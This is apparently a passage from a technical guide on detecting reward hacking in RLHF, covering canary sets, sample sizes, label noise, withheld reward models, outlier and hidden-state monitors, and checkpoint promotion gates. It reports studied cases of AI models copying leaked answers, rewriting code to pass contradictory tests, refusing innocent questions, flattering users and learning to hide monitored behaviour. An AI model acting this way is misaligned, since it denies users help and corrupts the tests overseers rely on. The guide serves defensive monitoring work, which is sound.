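Clear preferences are also more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 74% of the pairs where they had called it much better, but in only 59% where they had called it slightly better. These figures come from just 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on the clear pairs. A canary set should keep some close pairs too, because a policy that has lost variety produces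 mostly close pairs, and training still acts on the differences in their scores.

Meta also sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one when it collected its next batch of comparisons. Labels on these pairs show which model people prefer and test whether the reward model's scores match that preference.

### Behaviour items

A behaviour item is a prompt together with a check for one known failure. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness began to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a reward model not used in training penalized them.

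Engineers can make two items out of this. The first is a fixed pair, a helpful answer about yogurt and a refusal, which tests whether the reward model prefers the answer and can reveal the fault before training starts. The second is the prompt on its own, which tests whether the policy has begun to refuse. The set should also include some dangerous requests, so that engineers notice if a repair has made the policy answer everything.

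Counting a behaviour directly is far more sensitive than waiting for it to affect accuracy. A trick that appears in 2% of responses barely changes the accuracy on 200 fresh pairs, but about 8 of the 400 responses in those pairs will use it. If the starting model never used the trick, 8 cases are clear evidence of a change. A sample of 150 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one case. A program can count behaviours that are easy to define, such as refusals or a sudden growth in length.

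Engineers can only count the failures they have thought of. Researchers at Meta found by reading outputs that the third version of their chat model had become worse at writing rhyming poems. They had trained it only on responses from the previous version, and the problem eased when they added the best responses from all earlier versions. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update because it had no test for flattery. Someone should read a sample of responses at every check, and each new failure should become a behaviour item.

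### Impossible items

Impossible items began as an accident. One test suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had 47 questions about commercial contracts, and a mistake in writing it left one question with an absurd stored answer. To pass, a system had to flag the full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, but some agents passed because they had access to the file system, found saved results from earlier runs, and copied the stored answers. They scored 47 out of 47. With the files removed and the tools switched off, the same system scored 68.1%. Across six suites, agents that could read the answers always scored 100%, while scores without that access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

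Wahi now plants one such question in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. An unusual strength of this method is that engineers don't have to guess how the answers might leak. But a pass doesn't prove that answers leaked. It could also result from coincidence, an evaluator bug or, as Wahi notes, an ambiguous question.

False alarms can outnumber real ones because leaks are rare. Suppose the answers leak in 10 of 2,000 checks, and the model passes the impossible item in 9 of those 10. If it also passes in 2% of the other checks for innocent reasons, that adds about 40 false alarms. Only 9 of the 49 alarms, or 18%, are then due to a leak.

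A well-designed canary set produces fewer false alarms. An item with two possible answers is useless on its own because a guess passes half the time, so the stored answer should be free text that nobody would write by chance. Several items are better than one, though a single bug in the scorer could still make them all pass. Engineers can check for such a bug by sending an empty response through the scorer, which is at fault if the response passes.

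Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a check of this kind when they built the impossible coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests for existing tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. Then they ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on an empty one, both of which should fail. For tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, one of the two wrongly passed under 8.8% of the alterations that changed an expected value and 3.4% of those that added a contradictory test. The researchers removed these faulty alterations.

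Some tasks were still faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 tasks of the first type and 66 of 348 of the second because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files, for example by stopping them from compiling. A broken test file probably hides cheating, since most cheats would fail along with everything else.

A pass on these coding tasks means something different from a pass on Wahi's contract question, because the agents could read the tests and write code to satisfy them, against the instructions. GPT-5 did so on 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes fell to almost none. This result is encouraging for impossible items with hidden answers because it suggests that agents rarely pass by chance, at least in coding.

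The idea could extend to preference pairs. Engineers might include 20 pairs in which one response is plainly better and label the worse one as preferred. A sound reward model's preferences would match very few of these labels. If a retrained model's preferences matched most of them, it was probably trained on those pairs. This is still a proposal, since Wahi's evidence comes from optimizing prompts. A careful enough cheat could also fail the impossible items on purpose, so failing them does not prove that the answers are safe.

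### How many fresh pairs

Suppose engineers want to notice if accuracy on fresh pairs falls from 75% to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and they want an 80% chance of catching a real fall of this size. Write p and q for the two accuracies. The number of pairs needed at each of the two checkpoints is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.70, the result is 6.18 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 980 pairs at each checkpoint. If the engineers have measured the starting accuracy precisely enough to treat it as known, they need only about 480 pairs at the later checkpoint.

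| Fall to detect | Pairs at each of two checkpoints | Pairs if the starting accuracy is known |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 73% | 5,900 | 2,900 |
| 75% to 70% | 980 | 480 |
| 75% to 65% | 260 | 120 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, because the gap is squared. A fall of about seven points is realistic for a sharp change in the responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when LeVine and colleagues replaced some words in their test responses with random ones. Most teams can't afford enough human labels to detect a fall of two points.

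Meta's 1,000 held-out comparisons per batch are almost exactly enough to detect a five-point fall, but many checks are much smaller. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's verdicts as part of the reward and compared them with human consensus on 100 examples. The verdicts matched the consensus on 80%, but with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. With 100 fresh pairs at each checkpoint, engineers would catch a fall from 75% to 70% only about one time in five.

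Percentages can make a small sample look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi defends only one claim that an improvement carried over to unseen cases. His evidence is that the score rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimization and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. There were 19 held-out cases, so the 10.5-point rise amounts to two cases.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same prompt usually aren't, because a reward model that misranks one of them is more likely to misrank the others. If these errors have a correlation of 0.3, then 980 pairs built four to a prompt give only as much precision as about 520 independent pairs. For a given number of labeled pairs, using one per prompt gives the most precise estimate.

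### Errors in the labels

The sample sizes above are for accuracy as measured against the labels, and some labels are wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* treats error rates between 5% and 38% as realistic for human annotation. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. The reward model agrees with a label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

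observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

This is the symmetric case of a 1978 formula for estimating how common something is with an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to language models that act as judges. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 80% appears as 65%, and 70% appears as 60%, so a ten-point fall appears as five points. Engineers would need about 230 pairs at each checkpoint to detect this fall with perfect labels, but about 1,160 with these labels. Halving the gap multiplies the number of pairs needed by four, and the rest of the increase comes from the greater random variation in percentages near 50%.

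Asking three people to label each pair and taking the majority would cut the error rate from 25% to about 16%, if their mistakes were independent. The engineers would then need only about 570 pairs, but they would need 1,720 labels, compared with 1,160 if each pair were labelled once. It is therefore more efficient to label more pairs once each. Some pairs still need a second label, because agreement between labellers is the easiest way to estimate e. Two labellers who are each independently wrong 25% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs.

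Once engineers know e, they can recover the true accuracy as (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this type, using error rates estimated from a separate set of trusted labels. Dividing by (1 − 2e) also magnifies the sampling error, so the margin of error doubles when e is 25%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and it only works with a reasonable number of trusted labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the error rates was based on three labels, three of four corrected percentages were below zero.

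Engineers also need to remeasure the error rate, e, during the run. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing an old estimate on a new model assumes the judge's errors have stayed the same. Harder pairs produce more wrong labels. If e rises from 25% to 30% while the reward model's true accuracy stays at 80%, observed accuracy drops from 65% to 62%.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that labellers' mistakes are independent of the reward model's. Suppose the reward model ranks 160 of 200 pairs correctly, for a true accuracy of 80%, and labellers get 30 of the 200 wrong. If the mistakes are independent, observed accuracy is about 71%. But if confident filler misleads both the labellers and the reward model, the 30 wrong labels may all fall on pairs that the reward model also gets wrong, and observed accuracy is then 95%. A larger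 sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

Training can make this worse. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained with RLHF became more persuasive, and human evaluators accepted their incorrect answers more often. A steady result on fresh pairs is therefore reassuring only if someone with the time and knowledge to check the facts has labelled at least some of those pairs.

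### Who labels the pairs

Ordinary users or paid labellers can judge tone and usefulness, but specialized questions need experts. A language model is the cheapest labeller, and it can be used as long as it is not the reward model under test or a related model that makes the same errors. Its labels can be poor, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge picked the response that users clearly preferred only 59.6% of the time when the responses drew on the users' personal details. With labels that poor, a ten-point fall in the reward model's true accuracy appears as two points, and detecting it takes about 36 times as many pairs as with perfect labels. Judges do better on less personal tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that agreement was significantly higher when people worked with a language model than when the model labelled alone, but some pairs were ambiguous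 even to trained annotators.

Labellers should not see scores or model names. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing the judge's verdict on its labelling form pulls labellers towards that verdict. In a canary set, this would make the reward model look more accurate than it is. Engineers should also randomize the order of the responses and offer a "no difference" option so that labellers are not forced to guess.

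A few wrong labels can decide a close comparison. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels reduced one measured difference to zero. Labelling can also change during a run, as new people join or standards drift. Mixing some anchor pairs into every batch of fresh pairs helps detect this. If labellers no longer agree with the original labels on the anchor pairs, the labelling has changed, and a drop on the fresh pairs may be unrelated to the reward model.

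### Keeping items secret and replacing them

Engineers should split the data by prompt, because the reward model may recognize a prompt that appears in both training and testing even if the responses differ. They should then search the training data for near copies of the canary prompts. Wahi's system rejects edits that copy about ten or more words in a row from a case, and the same check works here. They should also store the answers where the policy cannot read them, which matters most when the policy is an agent with tools.

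People can leak a canary set as well. In Wahi's system, the component that proposes changes never sees the held-out cases, and the program that runs them reports only the overall pass rate. Even a single number leaks information about the set if people repeatedly use it to make decisions, such as which checkpoint to keep. But engineers have to look at individual failures to repair them. Once they have used an item to repair the reward model, that item can no longer show whether the repair works on new cases, so they need to keep others in reserve.

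Fresh pairs create the same conflict, because labelled examples of the policy's latest responses are also the best data for retraining the reward model. Meta held some back from every batch for testing and trained on the rest. Engineers can train on the held-back pairs once they have finished testing on them, but they should not test on those pairs again.

Anchor pairs should stay the same for the whole run. If some leak or turn out to have wrong labels, engineers should drop them and recompute the earlier results without them, so that the figures remain comparable. Engineers should add behaviour items as new failures come to light, and write new wordings of existing items in case the policy has learned to handle only the old ones. The prompts for fresh pairs may need to become harder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this with its training data, having annotators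 write more complex prompts after each round to target areas where the model lagged. But harder prompts change the accuracy by themselves, so a fixed share of the prompts should keep the original difficulty.

### How often to run the set

How often each check runs depends on how long it takes. Scoring the anchor pairs takes seconds or minutes, so engineers can do it at every checkpoint and after any change to the scoring code. Behaviour and impossible items take little more time if a program can check the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, measured the reward on held-out prompts every five steps, but this check is limited because it relies on the reward model's own scores.

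Human labels are slower to collect. *Llama 2* reports that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, which comes to 18 to 37 hours. A whole run could finish before the next weekly batch of comparisons arrived, so people tested the reward model between runs. During a run, Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

A team that wants human labels during a run can pause training until they arrive, or it can save a checkpoint and keep training while people label that checkpoint's responses. Continuing wastes less time if the labelers find no problem, but their labels are for a policy that is already hours old, so the team must keep every checkpoint it might need to go back to.

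The number of labels also limits the number of checks. A total of 3,000 labels allows six checks of 500 pairs, each just large enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% if the starting accuracy is known. With 30 checks, each would have only 100 pairs, too few to detect such a fall reliably. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six checks have about a 26% chance of producing at least one on a run whose accuracy has not fallen.

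## Warning signs that need no new human labels

While engineers wait for human labels on fresh pairs, a program or a second model can compute other signals in minutes from existing responses. None of these signals measures true quality, but a team can compute them at every checkpoint and treat an alarm as a reason to read some responses immediately and order the next batch of labels early.

### A reward model kept out of training

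One option is to score the policy's responses with a second reward model that never contributes to the reward. The two models' scores have different zeros and scales, so the raw gap between them means little. A more useful measure is the share of prompts on which the withheld model scores the current policy's response higher than the starting model's. If that share falls while the training reward model's score rises, the policy has probably learned to produce something that only the training reward model overrates.

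The sample can be very large because nobody has to label it. With 10,000 prompts the margin of error is about one percentage point, compared with seven for 200 human labels. But the smaller margin applies only to the withheld model's preferences, which may be wrong.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a withheld score while a policy trained on rubric rewards, which grade each response against a written checklist. On medical questions from outside the training set, the withheld score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44, which implies that the withheld score had fallen only about three points, to about 28%, and that most of the widening came from the rising proxy score. A gap can also widen this way during healthy training, so the direction of the withheld score is a better warning sign.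 In a second run, on science questions, the withheld score fell by 22 points.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which the same language model served as two judges and only the one that supplied the reward was biased. When the bias favoured certain words or self-praise, the biased judge's score kept rising while the clean judge's score fell or levelled off. In two other settings, the policy never exploited the bias. The clean judge lacked the planted bias by design, but a real withheld reward model may share the flaws of the one used for training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models that shared a pretraining seed overrated the responses that the others scored highest. A withheld reward model should therefore be built on a different pretrained model and, ideally, trained on different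 preference data.

Where questions have known answers, an answer key can replace the withheld model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information, with a programmed reward that gave separate credit for searching, citing and formatting. The training score stood at about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A score withheld from training can miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a programmed reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The withheld score, which they logged during training, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The trained model mostly stopped giving answers, and its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Yet the logged score stayed close to zero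 throughout training. On the test questions it would have dropped only from 0.10 to 0.03, because guessing and never answering both average about zero. A short script can measure the share of responses that contain an answer, which fell from 90% to 11%.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. To measure how much the models disagree, engineers put the scores on a common scale, compute their variance for each response and average it over many responses. A rise in this average suggests that the policy is writing text for which the reward models' training data did not determine the right score. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* performed about equally well on familiar data but tended to disagree on unfamiliar text, and their disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them. Disagreement could also rise because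 the policy has discovered a better way of answering.

Low disagreement is harder to interpret, because the members may all be making the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is its own. For J models whose own errors are independent,

disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

variance of the ensemble's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

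where Var means variance. Here are two invented ensembles of five models:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The ensemble with shared errors shows a tenth of the disagreement, but the error in its average score has five times the variance. Adding members would not help much, because the variance of the shared error, Var(c), does not depend on the number of members.

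No formula that uses only the members' scores can detect an error they all share. Suppose all five members give a padded response 3 points. The response may deserve 3, or it may deserve 1 and every member overrates it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared errors requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions.

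Random error in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the ensemble members share, because subtracting the same faulty figure from every score shifts them all together. If the measure's error has a variance of 0.3, the first ensemble's average error appears to have a variance of 0.50 instead of 0.20. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures with unrelated errors. They compute the ensemble's apparent error against each one and take the covariance of the two results, which cancels the measures' own errors on average. This works best with two very different measures, such as a program that checks answers and a judge from another model family.

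Ensemble disagreement is also a poor guide to which responses need a human label. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work on language reward models in which choosing training examples by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

### KL divergence

Most training software already logs KL divergence, so tracking it requires no extra logging. Gao and colleagues found that it rises steadily during reinforcement learning, so a rise alone is little evidence of a problem. More seriously, KL divergence can stay low while an exploit spreads, as in Wahi's example of three worthless responses.

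Suppose the starting model uses some trick in a share s of its responses and the policy now uses it in a share p. The KL divergence must then be at least

p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s))

The policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often it uses the trick. The table gives the minimum for a trick that has come to appear in half of all responses.

| Share of responses with the trick at the start | Minimum KL divergence when the share reaches 50% |
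|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.9 nats |
| 1% | 1.6 nats |
| 5% | 0.83 nats |
| 20% | 0.22 nats |

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, true quality peaked at 55 nats. An alarm set near that value would never go off for a trick that the starting model already used occasionally.

Sahoo and Shenk recorded KL values of only 0.0009 to 0.0073 at early checkpoints, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Training software often reports KL as an average per token. If these are per-token averages, the largest comes to about 1.8 nats over a 250-token response, which is still small. Engineers should check which unit their own logs use before comparing them with published values.

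### Changing the style but not the content

A perturbation test edits a response and checks how the reward model's score changes. To see whether the policy is exploiting style, engineers can strip headings and filler from its current responses while keeping the content, then score both versions. Suppose that early in a run this edit lowers the average score by 0.2 points. Later, the average score has risen by 1.5 points, and the same edit lowers it by 1.1. Style then accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5-point gain.

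A companion edit keeps the style but damages the content, for example by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one, and should lower the score. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library for testing AI judges, generates both kinds of edit because a judge that gives everything the same score would pass the style test. Afrin and Shihab describe a related method, evaluator stress tests, which uses controlled edits to separate gains in content from gains that exploit the evaluator. *EST-PRM* (2026) extends the idea to reward models that score each step of a solution, holding the correctness of the final answer fixed while varying how the reasoning is laid out.

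Engineers can also run perturbation tests on the reward model before training begins. *Reward Auditor* (2025) points out that a reward model may do very well on a clean test set but falter when the input contains typos or irrelevant details. Once a test has revealed such a weakness, engineers can repeat it on the policy's latest responses to see whether the policy has started to exploit that weakness.

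Like behaviour items, the edits cover only what someone thought to test, and they don't detect false content. Sahoo and Shenk checked whether the citations in their trained model's responses had the right form. Every case name they extracted passed, but the check could not show whether the cases existed. The edits can also change more than intended. For example, removing the headings from a long answer may make it harder to follow, and then part of the drop in score is deserved. Someone should read a sample of the edited responses before relying on the numbers.

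### Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

Responses that exploit a reward model may look unlike anything the starting model wrote. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a measure called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). A reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and computes the score from that list. The researchers built InfoRM, a reward model that is penalized during training for keeping information that does not help predict people's preferences. Its representations have 128 or 256 numbers.

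Engineers first run many of the starting model's responses through InfoRM and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their representations. For a response from the current policy with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. If one number in the list normally varies by 1 and another by 3, a shift of 3 is three standard deviations for the first but only one for the second.

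If the starting model's representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the list. Each response then has a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would lie at least as far out. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 for the starting model's responses, and the p-value drops below 0.01 once D² passes about 168. MOP is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01.

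When nothing has changed and the normality assumption holds, MOP should be near 1%. That means about 10 outliers in 1,000 responses, give or take 3, so 25 would be clear evidence of a change.

The real baseline rate of outliers can be much higher. Miao and colleagues filter out representations beyond a certain distance from the centre to make the data more nearly normal, but this also makes the usual spread look smaller than it is. Estimating Σ from too few responses is a bigger problem. With 128 numbers per representation and 1,000 responses, about 14% of new responses from an unchanged model would count as outliers, even if the data were perfectly normal. With 10,000 responses, about 1.4% would. Engineers should therefore measure the baseline on responses from the starting model that they didn't use to estimate Σ.

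Miao and colleagues tested MOP with learned rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In runs against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They had GPT-4 mark responses as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, and the marked responses were much more extreme outliers than the rest.

They also used MOP to stop a run early. They trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and had GPT-4 judge the results on two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Stopping early based on MOP gave substantially better win rates than the ordinary run. It also did better than training with a KL penalty whose strength they had tuned. This is encouraging, but it covers one model and relies on the same judge they used to define hacking. They also didn't compare MOP with a simpler rule, such as stopping every run at a fixed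 step, so some of the gain may come from stopping early rather than from using MOP to decide when.

The researchers restrict MOP to InfoRM because outliers in the latent space of an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A team with an ordinary reward model would have to train an InfoRM as well, even if only for monitoring.

MOP is also insensitive to a moderate shift that affects every response. If all responses moved by three standard deviations in the same direction, MOP would rise only from 1% to about 4%, because ordinary variation in the other 127 directions contributes so much to D². Comparing the policy's average representation with μ would reveal the shift. Padding that the starting model already produced occasionally may not create outliers, so MOP and KL divergence can both miss it.

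### Signals from inside the policy

Other recent work looks at the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before any hacking had appeared. They used programming tasks scored by a testing program, whose flaws let a model earn reward without solving the problem. A separate language model wrote examples in which someone exploits a flaw, considers doing so but solves the problem honestly, or never considers it. The researchers ran these examples through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked, and trained the monitor on the resulting hidden states.

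They then applied the unchanged monitor to 553 responses from a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. It flagged every hacked response and 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained passages that a language model judge had marked as hacking, including one response that settled on an exploit but ended before writing any code. The monitor scored a randomly chosen hacking token above a randomly chosen honest one 99.5% of the time. That figure excludes passages that only consider hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify.

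The monitor worked on a changed model, which matters for a signal that has to last a whole training run. But it was trained on examples of kinds of exploit the researchers already knew about. An unforeseen exploit would be a harder test, and so would a fault like confident filler, where it is hard to say which tokens are bad.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, provide some evidence that, with learned rewards, the policy's hidden states contain information related to quality. In the policy's deeper layers, two responses had more similar hidden states when people had given them the same preference label, and also when the reward model gave them similar scores. Huang and colleagues used this information to improve the reward model during training, so an alarm built on it would need its own test.

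### Predicting the onset of hacking before a run

A warning signal used as a training target can stop working, because the policy may learn to hide the behaviour it detects. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives this as one reason to predict hacking before a run begins and choose a safer training recipe. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses hack.

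SimHack simulates the onset of reward hacking without using a language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, hacked or neither. At each simulated step, it draws responses for the chosen prompts and updates their probabilities. It also updates the probabilities for other prompts, because a hack that earns reward on one task makes hacking more likely on others. The researchers fit the update rule to a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation for a new training recipe gives a range of steps at which hacking might begin.

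They built a dataset of 325 runs with 33 training recipes, all on programming tasks with a programmed reward and planted loopholes. In the main test, they fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with eight unseen recipes. The relative error in the median onset was 11.3%, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. Predicting five real runs from five others of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. A simulation can do better than real runs because onset varies so much between runs of one recipe that the median of five is a rough estimate.

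A starting model that hacked more often did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. More responses per prompt made the onset come earlier, and moving from easy prompts to hard ones also made hacking worse. The researchers used SimHack to choose a different order for the same training material, and confirmed in real runs that the new order nearly doubled the number of steps before the onset.

SimHack requires a reliable way to recognize hacking, earlier runs in which it occurred, and the same pool of prompts. These conditions are realistic for programming tasks with known loopholes but much harder to meet with a learned reward model, where nobody may know what the exploit will be. Onset is also defined as the point when half of all responses are hacks, which is far too late for a stopping rule. The prediction is more useful for planning, such as scheduling human labels well before the expected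 onset.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the training logs

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose a checkpoint using only data already recorded during training. For each question, the log contains eight answers, their rewards and the policy's probabilities for their tokens. The researchers measure uncertainty as the average negative log-probability per token. They score each checkpoint by the average reward on the most uncertain few percent of questions from the steps just before it, then keep the checkpoint with the highest score. The researchers reason that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so the hard ones reveal more about which checkpoint is best.

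They tested this by training three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on mathematics problems. For models trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they made 12 comparisons, covering three models on four benchmarks. The chosen checkpoint scored higher than the one picked by validation reward in eight, lower in three and the same in one. Many of the differences were within the variation between the three repeated runs. The method therefore seems about as good as using a validation set, without the need to run one.

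That result depends on a reward based on whether the answer is correct. With a learned reward model, the logged rewards are proxy scores, and the reward model may be least accurate on the questions where the policy is least certain. The same procedure could then select the checkpoint that best exploits the reward model.

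## Setting the threshold for promoting a checkpoint

A promotion gate should rest on evidence other than the proxy score, such as human ratings, answer keys and counts of known failures. Engineers then have to decide how good each result must be.

### Floors, margins and limits

A gate can combine three kinds of condition. A floor is a level every candidate must reach, such as refusing at least 98% of dangerous requests. A margin is the lead a candidate must have over the incumbent on the main measure of quality, such as how often raters prefer its responses. A limit is the most a protected measure may fall, such as two points of accuracy in mathematics during a run that isn't meant to improve mathematics.

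Limits on how far a score may drop need a fixed reference. If each candidate may score up to one point below the incumbent, ten promotions could lower the score by ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Also comparing every candidate with the starting model prevents this slow decline.

Engineers also have to decide whether to require evidence that a candidate is worse before blocking it, or evidence that it isn't before promoting it. Suppose they test mathematics on 500 questions, and the two checkpoints differ on 10% of them. The standard error of the measured change is then about 1.4 points. If the gate blocks a candidate only when the measured fall is statistically significant, a candidate whose true accuracy has fallen two points still passes 59% of the time. If the gate instead requires the data to rule out a two-point fall, a candidate whose true accuracy hasn't changed passes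 only 41% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% takes about 1,550 questions. The stricter rule makes sense for safety measures, where missing a fall does more harm than a delay.

Adding conditions never makes a wrong promotion more likely, because a candidate must pass all of them. But it blocks more good candidates. If an unchanged checkpoint has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent limits, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. It is better to protect a few important measures with large tests than many measures with small ones.

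### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

Suppose the incumbent answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and the candidate answers 365. If each had answered a different set of 500, this three-percentage-point lead would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The same lead is stronger evidence if both checkpoints answered the same questions. For example, both might have been right on 325 questions and both wrong on 110, and those questions do not help show which checkpoint is better. On the other 65, the candidate was right 40 times and the incumbent 25 times. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a split this favourable to the candidate only about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test again, applied to checkpoints instead of anchor pairs.

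The standard error of a paired gain is √(v/n), where n is the number of items and v is the share of items on which the checkpoints differ, minus the square of the gain. Here v is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.129, so the standard error is 1.6 points. Without pairing, each checkpoint would have to answer about 1,600 items to get the same standard error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured v from about 0.03 to 0.2 when language models rewrote their own instructions.

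Human raters can compare the two checkpoints' responses to each prompt. If they prefer the candidate on 110 prompts and the incumbent on 90, and see no difference on 300, the candidate wins 55% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52%. Both percentages come from the same weak evidence, a lead of 1.4 standard errors, so the rule for counting ties should be set in advance.

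Some differences between checkpoints are only software noise. When Hu and Tang scored the same model with the same instruction in different runs, with random sampling turned off, up to 9.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. The results varied with how the server grouped requests. Engineers should therefore rescore the incumbent alongside each candidate instead of reusing its old result.

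### A published gate

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an unusually complete gate for reinforcement learning. The team sets the thresholds before the run, a program applies them, and a candidate must pass all of them.

| Measure | Condition | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out results | Better than the base model by more than run-to-run variation can explain | Do not promote |
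| Size of the test | At least 500 items, more for small gains | Test again |
| Base model's score | From the same script as the candidate's | Block |
| Entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens) | Above a floor for this task and model | Run further tests |
| Reward variance | Above zero, with few prompts where all responses earn the same reward | Block if it has collapsed |
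| KL divergence | Below a ceiling set from stable runs | Block if better results come with high KL |
| Format and tool calls | No more than about 5% errors | Block |

The 500-item minimum came from Verma's mistake of choosing checkpoints based on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia dataset and 41.7% on a set of search questions in those small samples, but its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions each. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

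Those margins apply to a single score. When two checkpoints answer separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is 6.2 points, so a five-point lead could be chance. In a paired test, where both answer the same 500 questions, the margin falls to about 3.2 points if their scores differ on 13% of the questions. Five hundred questions is therefore a reasonable minimum if the test is paired, but an unpaired test needs more.

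The same-script rule matters because test settings can change a result more than training does. One trained model in the book beat its base model by 16.7 points on competition mathematics when it always chose the most probable next token, but scored 23.6 points below it when it could reason at length before answering. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of one search model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not yet know why. Comparing either figure with a base model's score from the other evaluation would be misleading.

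The KL ceiling comes from earlier runs that stayed stable, and a simple choice is the highest KL divergence any of them reached. With 19 such runs, a new healthy run just like them has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the ceiling. With only four, the chance is 1 in 5, so a team with little history should treat a breach as a reason to investigate.

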